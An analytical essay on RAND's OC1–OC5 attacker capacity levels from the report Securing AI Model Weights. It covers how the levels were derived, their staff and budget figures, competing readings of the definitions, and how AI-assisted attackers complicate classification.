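# RAND's operational capacity levels OC1–OC5: how they define attackers and how AI assistance changes their use

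## What the OC levels are for and how RAND made them

The operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, are a five-step scale of how capable and well resourced a cyberattack is. OC1 covers attacks by an amateur with a few days to spend, and OC5 covers the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, published the scale in a report in May 2024 and lightly revised the report that June. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) made the scale for the narrow purpose of describing possible attackers in that report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which examines what it would take to stop someone stealing an advanced AI model.

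For each level, RAND described an imaginary team by its size, skill, time, budget, and whether it had tools and footholds from earlier work. Readers can place a real attack by comparing it with these teams. The comparison is inherently rough, and it gets harder when the attacker hands part of the work to AI, because the 2024 descriptions give team size as a number of people.

### What a thief gets

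Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They cost far more to produce than to use. Nevo and colleagues cite training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Anyone who copies the weights avoids the computing bill, the data collection and the research that went into training.

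*Securing AI Model Weights* focuses less on the money lost in a theft than on what the thief can then do. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse and refuse requests, but it can't do either for a copy running on someone else's machines. Refusals trained into the model don't help much either, since a person who holds the weights can usually train the refusals out. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk about the project, Lahav and Nevo concluded that "you can't be safe if you're not secure."

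In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, lead author Sella Nevo addressed the objection that a stolen model soon becomes outdated. He thought the objection has some force if the concern is competition between countries, though a theft might still bring years of advantage. If the concern is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, he thought it hardly matters that the company has a better one a few months later.

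Weights are also easier to guard than the other things a thief might want. They fill terabytes, and most people who use a model never need to read them directly. A model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many staff have to know it. The 2024 report therefore covers only weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted the framework to techniques and know-how.

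Not everyone agreed that weights needed this much protection. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, an article on RAND's earlier work, quoted a Stanford policy brief that found only limited evidence of extra risk from models with openly available weights. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, thought it was too late to control model weights at all. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, accepted that the open models of the day did not pose the biggest risks, but still spent almost half his time protecting one file of model weights. Nevo and colleagues mostly avoid this argument by addressing whichever models someone has already judged worth securing, so a reader can use the OC levels without taking a side.

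RAND had no public example of a determined attacker taking closely guarded weights, so it had to reason from break-ins at other kinds of target. By 2024 two capable models had leaked, Meta's Llama and one from the French company Mistral, but Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that neither was the kind of event the report was about. Meta had been giving Llama to nearly anyone who asked, and Mistral's chief executive claimed to have distributed his model quite openly to clients.

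### Promises without a yardstick

In late 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy that tied the precautions the company would take to a model's dangerous capabilities. Such policies often define their levels by the threat actors a model should be safe from, but RAND (2024) observed that they lacked any concrete plan for the security measures. If a company promises to keep out criminal gangs, for example, an outsider can't tell how well funded a gang it means or what defences would fulfil the promise.

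Existing security standards did not settle what robust security requires. The best-known general one, the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of a family of standards that has moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. That works well enough for a firm that bears its own losses. RAND was concerned about firms whose failure would hurt other people, because two such firms can follow the same flexible framework and reach very different conclusions about what robust security requires.

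Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that people kept asking whether AI systems were secure, but that the question has no useful answer until one adds "against whom, and with what resources", because nothing is perfectly secure. The OC levels define those attackers and their resources.

RAND also created a scale of security levels for defenders, SL1 to SL5. It defined each level by the operations that a system at that level should stop, so the two scales share their numbering.

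| Attacker's level | RAND's title | What the matching security level should do |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | SL1 can likely thwart them |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | SL3 can likely thwart them |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
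| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | SL5 could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

The wording is weaker in the last row, for SL5, a level RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach. Even in the other rows, successful defense is only likely, so a criminal syndicate could still breach a company at SL3.

Lahav and Nevo hoped the pairing would let an official with no technical training tell a company how secure it needs to be, without needing an opinion on particular safeguards. The official could say that the company is at SL3, roughly secure against non-state attackers, and that the government wants it at SL5, the level it would need against China. But because each SL is defined by an OC level, anyone who places an expected attack one level too low will also choose defences one level too weak.

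### How the authors built it

RAND had published an interim report in 2023, by Nevo, Lahav and three others. VentureBeat's account of that work lists 40 distinct ways of attacking model weights, while the final version has 38. Jason Matheny left the author list for the final version, and Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley joined it. All the final authors worked at RAND except Dan Lahav, who was at the security company Pattern Labs.

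RAND based the levels mainly on interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion counts 31, but the difference doesn't affect the levels). Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, and six held other senior posts there. Six were government national-security staff who specialise in information security, and six came from the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations and two specialists in insider threats. Eighteen of the 32 therefore worked, or had worked, at frontier AI organisations, whose model weights are at stake. Only six came from government, although governments know most about what OC4 and OC5 operations look like.

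The RAND team also read academic papers, official documents, commercial security reports and press coverage. Nevo said the whole effort took more than a year and cited several hundred sources. The team then worked in four steps.

1. In consultation with experts, they wrote the five OC levels.
2. They listed the attack vectors, meaning the ways in which an attacker could advance towards stealing weights. A vector made the list if they found a real case of its success, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public.
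3. They estimated how likely an operation at each OC level is to succeed with each vector, on a feasibility score from 1 to 5. Experts gave first estimates, criticised drafts and then argued the results out in workshops.
4. They defined the five security levels and sorted protective measures into them.

A rule links the third step to the fourth. A measure against a given vector belongs in the lowest security level whose matching OC level scores above 1 on that vector, meaning the attacker has better than about a one-in-five chance of success. An armed break-in scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so the rule puts protection against it in SL4. RAND used the rule as a guide and also weighed how measures work together and how many independent layers a system needs. It went back to the experts repeatedly during this process.

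The first step deserves the closest scrutiny from anyone assigning an attack to an OC level, but it is also the least explained. The method chapter covers it in two sentences, with no calculation behind the headcounts and budgets and no set of past operations as their source. The numbers are best treated as agreed markers that informed people found sensible, not as measurements. They are too imprecise to support an argument that depends on a few thousand dollars either side of a budget line.

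The experts also agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Speaking to Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo rejected both extremes, which still leaves a wide range of possible views between them. He argued that too many well-run organisations have suffered breaches for the optimists to be right, and that states have failed to get some of the secrets they wanted.

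### Five resources on one ladder

The levels classify operations. An operation is one attack campaign against one target, and the same attacker can run a cheap one this month and an expensive one the next. Nevo and colleagues put a capable hacker group's untargeted or low-priority attacks in OC2, although the same group might reach OC3 when it commits all its resources. States also operate at more than one level. The strongest can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 for a handful. Nevo compared the difference to that between a country's army and its special forces. Knowing that a state carried out an attack is therefore not enough to determine its level. Nevo and colleagues don't always keep operations and attackers separate. They write of the "set of actors within OC3", and most of the titles in the table suggest a kind of attacker, but they warn that a title is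 only an intuitive example and that the definition beneath it takes precedence.

The boundaries between levels are thresholds on a continuum. Each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" its reference team, so the team is a ceiling for its level. Read strictly, this puts an operation in the lowest level whose team it does not exceed. But RAND also tells readers to look for the category that "best fits", which can give a different answer. The budget ceilings rise tenfold or a hundredfold from one level to the next, so an operation that slightly exceeds the OC2 ceiling is still much closer to OC2 than to OC3. Given the word "roughly", best fit seems the fairer reading in such a case, and the assessor should say that the case is close.

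Each level also includes, by definition, the capacities of all those below it, so a company that can hold off OC3 attackers need not plan separately for amateurs. The defenses are cumulative too, and the SL3 measures begin with everything in SL1 and SL2.

Nevo and colleagues combined funding, expertise, workforce size, existing access to the target and infrastructure into one scale, although these vary separately. They cite STIX, a standard for describing cyber threats that treats some of these aspects individually, but they chose a single scale because AI companies and policymakers were trying to match rising model capabilities with rising security requirements, which requires steps in a definite order. A profile with five separate entries would describe an attacker better, but a company could not tell from it which of two attackers to prepare for first.

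The loss is clearest with insiders, who have no obvious place on a scale of money and staff. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget and little hacking skill, but already have access to the weights. RAND put insiders at OC3, alongside criminal syndicates, because the two cost about the same to defend against, even though the measures only partly overlap. Nevo added that either can be expected to get past the first line of defence, because the insider starts behind it and the syndicate knows software flaws that the defender doesn't. The choice is reasonable for planning defences, but it bases the level on the cost of defence rather than the attacker's strength, which is used elsewhere on the scale. As a result, readers can't tell from the label "OC3" alone whether to expect skill or access.

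The scale has no rule for weighing dollars, people and weeks against each other, so it doesn't clearly classify a rich attacker with poor hackers or a brilliant pair with no money. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that the levels are simplified, and advise readers to adjust their defences wherever the threat they expect differs from the level's description.

The simplification does little harm when an attacker's resources rise together, as they mostly do in human organisations, where more money hires more and better people, who build more infrastructure. AI assistance weakens that link because it can supply skill and labour without extra staff. An AI-assisted attacker may match the OC1 team in headcount and a much higher level in skill. Clinton told VentureBeat that he worried about attackers finding vulnerabilities far more easily than before, and guessed that within a year or two everyone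 would be patching software every day.

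## The five definitions, figure by figure

RAND's definitions of the five OC levels are dense, so the table below splits them into parts. The e-book edition of the 2024 report shows the definitions as an image, so a text search will miss them, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the text with every number unchanged.

| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Amateur attempts | Professional opportunistic efforts | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions |
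| Staff | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Skill | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Broadly capable in information security | Experienced information security professionals | Experience in several fields, such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | The same fields, but years ahead of the public state of the art |
| Time | Several days | Several weeks | Several months | A year | Years |
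| Budget, up to | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Infrastructure | None beforehand | Personal, already in place | Major, already in place | Vast | State-level, decades in the making |
| Access to the target | None beforehand | None beforehand | None beforehand for outsiders; significant for insiders | No mention | "Access developed over decades" |
| State resources | None | None | None | Legal cover, interception of communication infrastructure, and more | Same as OC4 |
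| Examples | Many hobbyists; experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks | Many professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority jobs | Many famous criminal groups; well-funded terrorists; industrial spies; disgruntled employees | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

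The staff, time and budget rows give ceilings, while the titles and examples are only illustrations. In the access row, RAND rules out earlier access to the target at OC1 and OC2, and for the outside team at OC3. It doesn't mention access to the target at OC4, and at OC5 it lists decades of access without specifying to what. A company planning for OC4 or OC5 therefore shouldn't assume that the attacker starts from outside.

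### What each level adds

The OC1 reference team is one person with some professional knowledge of security, several days and up to $1,000, but no servers, tools or footholds from earlier work. The level has no lower limit, so it also includes everyone less able than that. Some experienced hackers fall into OC1 too when they send the same attack to everyone and hope that someone is vulnerable, because such an operation makes little use of their skill. The budget can buy more than it might seem to, because criminals sell ready-made services. RAND cites a phishing service (phishing uses fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords) that reportedly cost $400 a month.

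OC2 is still one person, but a "broadly capable" one with weeks instead of days and ten times OC1's budget. The attacker also has personal infrastructure in place before the operation begins. RAND doesn't define infrastructure, but it most naturally means the attacker's own machines, accounts and tools. Someone who already has these can spend all of those weeks on the target, while the OC1 attacker has to set up first. "Opportunistic" in the title fits an attacker who would move on if the target proved difficult, and RAND describes the attacks that SL2 should stop as moderate in effort or nontargeted.

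OC3 is the first level at which the attacker is a team. It has ten experienced professionals, who can divide the work and keep at it for months, and a budget of $1 million. RAND gives market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know of or hasn't yet fixed. The cheapest would use up the whole OC2 budget, while an OC3 team could afford several at the lower end of the range, though not the most expensive. RAND advises defenders to assume that OC3 attackers may have "spent more time researching the system than its developers". The level also includes insiders, who have access instead of money and skill.

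At OC4 the team, the budget and the range of skills all grow. RAND lists human intelligence gathering and physical operations alongside cybersecurity, so the team can target a company's staff and buildings as well as its computers. This is also the first level with state resources. RAND says the top countries carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but cites no source. A hundred operations at the full OC4 ceiling would take 10,000 people and $1 billion a year, so many of them are probably well below the ceiling.

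The OC5 reference team has 1,000 people, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND describes its state resources in the same words as at OC4. OC5 differs in kind from OC4 in its expertise, which is years ahead of anything public, and in its infrastructure and access, which took decades to develop. RAND describes dedicated teams that can tailor research to each targeted organisation, and says that even the most advanced states mount such operations infrequently. It counts OC4 operations per year but gives no period for its "handful" of OC5 operations, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a ratio of ordinary to top-priority work.

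### Labour and money at each level

RAND does not define "several" or "years", so calculating totals requires assumptions. The next table uses four for "several", three for "years", and 260 working days per year. The last column shows the range of rates if "several" means three to six and "years" means two to five.

| Level | Labour at the ceiling | Budget per person-year | Range under other assumptions |
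|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 4 working days | $65,000 | $43,000–$87,000 |
| OC2 | 20 working days | $130,000 | $87,000–$173,000 |
| OC3 | 40 person-months (3.3 person-years) | $300,000 | $200,000–$400,000 |
| OC4 | 100 person-years | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| OC5 | 3,000 person-years | $333,000 | $200,000–$500,000 |

The yearly rates for OC1 and OC2 are artificial, since neither operation lasts close to a year. Expressing them per working day, as $250 and $500, is more natural.

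Budgets rise by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100 from one level to the next. On the same assumptions, labour rises by factors of about 5, 43, 30 and 30. OC1 and OC2 both have one person, so the increase in labour between them comes entirely from the longer time. From OC3 to OC4, labour grows three times as much as the budget, so the budget per person-year drops from about $300,000 to $100,000. It would still drop if "several months" meant any number below twelve, rather than the four assumed here.

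Experienced state operatives, who have a wider range of skills, appear to cost a third as much as criminals, probably because the operation's budget leaves out much of what they use. A criminal team with $1 million may have to buy a tool that an intelligence agency already has, and the agency's operation doesn't pay for the agency's buildings, training or phone-tapping equipment either.

Leaked US budget documents give a rough idea of the full cost. *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, a 2013 Washington Post story carried by the Daily Herald, describes GENIE, a programme in which US specialists break into foreign networks and keep hidden access to them. The National Security Agency (NSA) gave it $652 million in fiscal 2013, and it had 1,870 staff in 2011. That comes to roughly $350,000 per person, three and a half times the OC4 rate. If GENIE's rate applied to OC4, a hundred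 people would cost $35 million for a year, and about $25 million of that would fall outside the operation's $10 million budget.

This comparison is loose because the staff and budget figures come from different years and a single agency, and many of the intelligence agencies in OC4 pay lower wages than the NSA. Rounding could also explain the drop. RAND chose powers of ten for every budget, and rounding to the nearest power of ten can change a number by a factor of about three. If RAND had written $30 million for OC4, the rate would have matched OC3's. The drop is therefore consistent with large costs outside the budget, but it doesn't measure them.

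The rate rises at OC5 even though those operations can draw on even more existing infrastructure. RAND's remark about research tailored to each target suggests that a top-priority operation may need tools nobody has built yet, and its budget then has to cover their development. A shorter reading of "years" would make the rate higher still, while a ten-year operation would bring it down to the OC4 rate.

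RAND also doesn't say whether its budgets include wages. At OC1 they presumably don't, because a hobbyist doesn't pay themselves, and a criminal group that splits its takings may have no payroll either. Any comparison of a real operation with these ceilings needs to treat wages the same way at every level. The choice matters a great deal at OC4, where wages alone could use up most of the $100,000 per person.

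### Costs outside the operation's budget

All five definitions give the time and budget spent "on the specific operation", so those figures exclude whatever the attacker already had. RAND describes that separately and does not estimate its cost. The OC1 budget is the only one that comes close to the whole cost of the attack, because the OC1 attacker starts with nothing in place.

A common way to judge whether an attack is feasible is to ask what it would cost. RAND's example is an estimate of $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit for the Chrome browser, meaning a way of using a flaw in it to run the attacker's own code. That figure is reasonable for an attacker starting from nothing. But states routinely build such tools and reuse them, so the marginal cost, which is what one more operation costs once the attacker has paid for the tools, is far lower for them.

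A $500,000 exploit costs fifty times the OC2 budget, and an OC3 team that bought it for one job would spend half its budget. If a state used the same exploit in 50 operations, the average cost would be $10,000 per operation, and a fifty-first use would cost almost nothing more.

Tools can last long enough for this kind of reuse. RAND cites its own 2017 research, in which a median of five years passed between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider detecting it. Flaws in widely used software are harder to find, but they are especially good investments for a large organisation because they work against many targets.

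Reusing a tool still has an expected cost, because each use could reveal it. If a state thinks that one use of a $500,000 exploit has a 2 percent chance of exposing the exploit, the expected loss is $10,000. RAND makes a similar point about attacks on the encryption or authentication that protects a system. A state with such a capability could easily use it 10,000 times a year, but would still have to choose its targets because every use raises the risk of detection. A capable state may therefore save its best tools for operations it cares about more than an ordinary OC4 operation.

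An investigator can therefore infer little from an exploit's market price about what a state attacker spent on the operation. The attacker may have bought the exploit for this operation, built it years ago or already used it dozens of times. The total market price of everything found on a victim's network is closer to what a newcomer would have to pay for the same attack. That estimate can be useful, but it isn't the figure the OC definitions cap.

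Fixed costs can be very large. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense set aside $2.6 billion for cyber training in 2020, on top of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations. No single operation's budget would include that training. The leaked documents in the Daily Herald story show that the NSA planned to spend $25.1 million in one year on software vulnerabilities from private sellers, in addition to the tools it designed itself. That sum is about two and a half times an OC4 budget, so the purchases make sense only if many operations share them.

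Criminals and hobbyists also benefit from reuse, though less. An OC3 team starts with major infrastructure. A phishing service that sells subscriptions spreads its development costs over all its customers, but each customer must pay every month and gets the same tool as everyone else.

### Quantities and conditions

An attacker can have a little more or less staff, time or money, and can sometimes substitute one for another, for example by hiring more people to finish sooner. Legal cover, intercepted communications and expertise years ahead of the public are better understood as things an attacker either has or lacks, and a larger budget won't reliably supply them.

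RAND doesn't define legal cover, but presumably it means that the people carrying out the operation needn't fear prosecution in their own country. Raising $10 million doesn't give a gang this protection. The gang might bribe a police officer or work from a country that ignores its crimes, but that protection is narrower and easier to lose. Interception of communication infrastructure means tapping the networks that carry other people's messages, which a state can often do by ordering its own telecoms companies to cooperate.

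Legislation can also give a state zero-days that other attackers would have to pay for. China requires people who discover zero-days to tell the state before they tell the company whose product is affected, and RAND expects the Chinese government to see most flaws reported from China before anyone fixes them. The cost doesn't come out of any individual operation's budget. RAND thinks this larger supply changes the defender's problem altogether, because measures that can stop an attacker with two zero-days may fail against one with fifty.

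RAND gives historical examples of being years ahead of public knowledge. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, became public in the late 1980s. IBM had discovered it by 1974, when the NSA already knew about it. In another case, Chinese state hackers acquired an NSA exploit and used it at least four years before its public discovery.

A private firm can also be ahead of the public in one area. For years, the spyware company NSO Group had a way into iPhones that let its clients run software on any of them without the owner noticing. And if zero-days typically stay secret for five years, almost anyone who holds one is years ahead of the public on that flaw. The OC5 definition requires a lead across "a variety of relevant professions", so buying a single exploit does not satisfy it. Such a broad lead is much harder to find outside a state.

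Infrastructure can be measured, but RAND grades it only by adjectives: personal, major, vast and state-level. The NSA's GENIE programme shows how large the top end can be. In 2011 it had implants (hidden software or hardware that keeps access open) active on 68,975 machines, and it expected to control at least 85,000 by the end of 2013. Its 1,870 staff could make full use of only 8,448 of the machines it had in 2011, about one in eight. The NSA was already turning to an automated system that the documents described as able to manage "potentially millions" of implants. An attacker can therefore have far more access than its headcount would suggest, and it will already have broken into many of those targets before it plans its next operation.

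RAND views the levels as thresholds on a continuum. That works well for money and staff, since there are teams of every size between ten and a hundred. It works less well for legal cover and state interception, because OC3 has neither and OC4 has both. OC4 and OC5 have the same state resources, so the boundary between them depends on scale, on how far ahead the expertise is, and on decades of preparation.

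### The evidence behind the figures

RAND gives four figures on the scale of state operations and investment: 231 US cyber operations in 2011, the Defense Department's cyber budget, a Chinese workforce of more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korean spending of roughly $400 million to $800 million. These figures make it easy to believe that some states can operate at the top two levels, but they provide little basis for setting the boundaries between levels.

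The first data point mostly covers activity other than theft. The 231 operations were "offensive" in the US government's sense, which means they aimed to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or machines. US doctrine calls secret access for collecting information "exploitation", and stealing model weights would fall under that. The figure therefore shows that the state was very active, but it doesn't measure how often the state stole information. Nearly three-quarters of the operations were against what the budget called top-priority targets. That would be about 170 in one year, far more than the handful in OC5, so an agency's own "top priority" label can't be used to identify OC5 operations.

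GENIE is a closer comparison, and its figures suggest that most operations of this type are smaller than the OC4 ceiling of a hundred people for twelve months. With 1,870 people, it could have staffed only about 18 operations of that size at a time. Other US agencies also have hackers, and the programme has had more than a decade to grow, but a country that runs more than 100 OC4 operations a year is probably not staffing each one at the ceiling.

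The Chinese figure seems to rest on a ratio. According to Semafor's *Chinese hackers outnumber FBI agents by at least 50 to 1*, FBI director Christopher Wray told a congressional committee in April 2023 that China's hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by that margin even if all those staff worked only on China. RAND writes that Wray "implied" a workforce of more than 175,000, which would follow if the FBI had about 3,500 cyber agents and analysts. Even if the total is right, it doesn't show how many of those people would work on any one target, or how skilled they are.

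The spending figures also need care. RAND writes that the Defense Department "allocated" its $3.7 billion, but the article it cites is from March 2019 and, going by its title, describes a budget request. The North Korean estimate comes from a 2015 BBC report on a defector's warnings. Taking that estimate at face value, a $1 billion operation spread over three years would cost $333 million a year, or about 40 to 80 percent of what North Korea was said to spend on all cyber operations. The country could run a smaller operation that still exceeded the OC4 ceiling, but one at the OC5 ceiling would leave much less money for its other cyber operations.

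All four figures are totals for a country or its agencies, whereas the OC definitions specify the team size, duration and cost of a single operation. Figures for single operations are missing partly because of secrecy. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Those experts may have had good reasons to think that a standard state operation takes about 100 people and $10 million, but readers can't check those reasons.

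RAND's account of its interviews doesn't show how it derived the figures either. The published list of initial questions covers attack methods, defences and the scope of the project, but not how many people an operation needs or what it costs. In later rounds, RAND sent experts the OC categories and invited changes. This gave them a chance to object to badly wrong figures, but that is a different task from choosing between $10 million and $30 million.

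The 2026 report tested the figures again, but only weakly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts to evaluate the attackers' capacities before a workshop in May 2025, in which half of them took part remotely in their own time. The team sizes and budgets did not change. The experts may have thought they were still about right, but RAND also had a practical reason to keep them, since new figures would have given its two reports different versions of the same five levels.

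## Deciding which part of a definition settles a case

The title, reference team and examples at each level usually agree. When they don't, RAND's one rule is that the definition supersedes the title.

The rule leaves open whether the sentence with examples belongs to the definition, but this makes little difference because most of the examples are qualified by "many". OC3, for instance, includes the operations of "many" famous criminal groups without specifying which ones. Nobody should argue a case from the wording of a title either, because the wording varies. In the table of expert scores, Nevo and colleagues call the OC4 institutions "major" instead of "leading" and join the two halves of OC3's title with "or" instead of "and".

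That leaves the reference team, which people use in different ways. Under the spending reading, an operation's level depends on the staff, time and money it uses. Under the capability reading, it depends on which reference team could achieve as much. Many people ignore the reference team and assign a level by who carried out the operation, such as a criminal group or a state. This is the actor reading. If a gang of ten spends $800,000 over four months and achieves about as much as one would expect, all three readings give OC3. The choice of reading matters when an attacker does much better or worse than its size suggests.

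### Why the type of attacker can't decide

The actor reading is the easiest to apply and to rule out. Skilled hackers can appear at OC1, OC2 or OC3, depending on how much effort they put into a target, so knowing only that a famous gang was responsible leaves a range of budgets from $1,000 to $1 million. The difference between "completely untargeted" attacks at OC1 and "untargeted" ones at OC2 is also very small, and readers can tell them apart only by using the reference teams.

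The same problem arises at the higher levels, since one state can run both OC4 and OC5 operations, depending on priority. The definitions don't rule out smaller operations by the same state. Suppose five government hackers spend two months and $50,000 attacking a company, using only methods that a criminal group could use. An OC3 team could have done as much, so the operation is OC3 at most. If the same five people relied on messages that their government had intercepted, no criminal group could match them and OC4 would fit better. They have legal cover in both cases, but it affects the level only if it lets them try something that a criminal group would find too risky.

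Some attackers don't fit any of the examples well. A large technology company spying on a rival might have more money than many intelligence agencies, but it has no state resources. The nearest example is "industrial espionage organizations" at OC3, but that level may be far too low for a company that spent $50 million on the attempt.

### What the wording favours

RAND bases the levels on the "resources and capabilities available to the operation". This wording counts against classifying operations by actor, since a government may have billions of dollars while one of its operations has $200,000. It also counts against classifying them strictly by spending, since a state that reuses a tool it built years ago spends almost nothing on it, but the tool is still available to the operation. "Available" makes most sense as whatever the attacker committed to this operation, including things it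 already had. If it covered everything the attacker could have used, skilled hackers would never appear at OC1.

Each definition then opens with "Operations roughly less capable than or comparable to", followed by the team, so it compares capability. The headcount, time and budget describe the imaginary team, and an operation doesn't need ten people to be comparable to a team of ten. If Nevo and colleagues had wanted to sort operations by size, they could have used a shorter phrase, "operations with up to ten people and $1 million".

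The words "up to" appear only before the budget, so the budget is the most the reference team can spend. It can rule out a level because an operation cost too much, but not because it cost too little. An $800 operation fits within all five budgets, so putting it in OC1 requires another rule. The capability reading's rule is to choose the least capable team that could have done as much.

RAND's advice to look for the category that "best fits" the details of the operation gives the spending reading more support, because those details could well include staff and money. But in the same sentence RAND advises readers to adapt their defences if the attacker they expect has different capabilities from the level's, so even here the reason for finding a match is to learn what the attacker can do.

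The purpose of the scale also favours judging a case by capability. RAND defines the matching security levels by what a system needs to thwart "increasingly capable operations". A company that loses its weights is no better off if the attack was cheap, and it needed the same defences either way.

None of this is conclusive. In 2024 an attacker's money, people and skill mostly rose together, so RAND may never have had to choose among these readings. But for anyone who has to choose now, the text supports the capability reading more than either alternative.

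### The case for counting people and money

The best argument for the spending reading is that outsiders can check it. They can use court records, seized computers and payment records to find out how many people took part, for how long and at what cost. Nobody can observe whether ten experienced professionals would have got equally far, so two assessors who agree on every fact about an attack can still disagree about that.

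This advantage holds for amateurs and criminals but mostly disappears for states, which rarely reveal what they spent. The capability reading also gets harder at that point, because RAND's experts agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about OC1 to OC3. The checkable figures are therefore most useful at the levels where expert judgement is also most reliable, and neither helps an assessor much at the top of the scale.

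Counting people and money also keeps assessors from judging an attack by its results. An amateur who finds a careless company may steal the same files an intelligence agency would have, and an assessor who looks only at the files might report an OC4 attack. RAND dealt with this in its feasibility scores by assuming the victim was an average technology company with commonly available security. The capability reading needs a similar assumption. Assessors should judge an operation by what it could do against a stated set of defences, regardless of what it got from one victim.

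Luck can mislead an assessor in the same way. If 1,000 amateurs each have a one-in-1,000 chance of getting into a company, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one will succeed. An amateur who gets in this way has still run an OC1 operation. The company may need better defences, but that would be because it faces so many attempts, not because any one of them is strong.

A policymaker would also want to know the cost. If an attack that used to take an OC3 team now costs $900, far more people can attempt it, and someone who reads only "OC3" won't know that.

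It makes sense to set the level by capability and report the spending next to it. Staff and money are still good evidence of capability when there is nothing better. A company planning for future attacks is usually in that position, because it has no results to examine. Staff and money become poor evidence when there is a specific reason to think the attacker got more for its money than the reference team would have.

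### Placing an operation, step by step

RAND doesn't set out a procedure for choosing a level. The following order fits its wording.

1. Decide what counts as the operation, meaning one campaign against one target. If the attacker sent the same attack to thousands of companies, count only the effort that went into this one, which is usually very little.
2. Find out whether anyone inside the target took part. If an employee acted alone, the operation is OC3 and the remaining steps only add detail. If outsiders recruited or placed the employee, treat OC3 as the minimum and carry on.
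3. List the staff, skill, time and money that went into the operation. List separately the tools, servers and access that the attacker already had. Mark which entries are known and which are guesses.
4. Look for anything that a lower-level team could not have bought. An operation that depended on state resources, such as intercepted communications, is at least OC4. One that depended on expertise years ahead of the public in several professions is OC5.
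5. Begin with the lowest level that is still possible, and ask whether its reference team would have had about the same chance of success against the same defences. If not, move up a level and ask again.
6. Compare the answer with the figures from step 3. If they suggest a different level, look for a reason, such as AI assistance or a reused tool. If there isn't one, the estimate of capability is probably wrong.
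7. Write down the level, the next most plausible level and the spending. Read the title only now, in case it would give someone else the wrong idea.

Step 2 comes early because insiders are the one group that Nevo and colleagues assign to a level without comparing them to a team. Step 4 comes before the main comparison because it can rule out several levels at once, often on firmer evidence. For example, investigators may be able to show that an attacker relied on intercepted messages even when they don't know how many people worked on the operation.

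Step 5 is difficult because Nevo and colleagues didn't specify which tools their teams have, and ten experienced professionals with the AI systems of late 2026 can do more than the same ten could in early 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026 without adding a date. A team equipped as in 2024 is the more useful comparison for anyone who relies on the 2024 security levels, because experts chose the defences in those levels with such teams in mind. An assessor who prefers a present-day team should say so, since that choice alone can change the OC level.

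Two assessors who follow the procedure may still disagree, but they should at least be able to see where, for instance on whether the attacker had inside help or how good a ten-person team is.

### Three invented cases

A professional hacker working alone spends three weeks and $4,000 trying to break into an AI start-up, using servers she already owns. The company's employees notice her and she gives up. This is an OC2 operation because an OC2 team would have had about the same chance of success, while an OC1 team, with only days to work and no servers of its own, would have had a worse chance. The number of people, the budget and the type of attacker also suggest OC2. Her failure doesn't change the level, since even a well-matched team sometimes fails.

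In the second case, fourteen criminals work on one company for five months and spend $1.4 million. They exceed the OC3 team in headcount, budget and effort (70 person-months against roughly 40). But the OC4 team has 100 people, $10 million and 1,200 person-months, so the gang is much closer to OC3 on every measure. It also has no state resources, and nobody in it knows how to recruit spies or get into buildings. All three readings give OC3. The assessor should still record that the gang exceeded the OC3 figures, because a company that prepares only for the OC3 reference team may be slightly underprepared for this gang.

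Suppose a student with little security training pays $900 to use an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. He gives it a company's name and leaves it to work for six days, and it gets most of the way to the weights. Investigators rerun the agent against ten copies of the company's network, and it gets equally far in seven. Specialists they consult estimate that a lone professional with several weeks would get that far about one time in ten, and a ten-person team with several months about seven times in ten.

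| Invented case | Actor reading | Spending reading | Capability reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone professional, 3 weeks, $4,000 | OC2 | OC2 | OC2 |
| Fourteen criminals, 5 months, $1.4 million | OC3 | OC3, over the ceiling | OC3 |
| Student with an AI agent, 6 days, $900 | OC1 | OC1 | OC3 |

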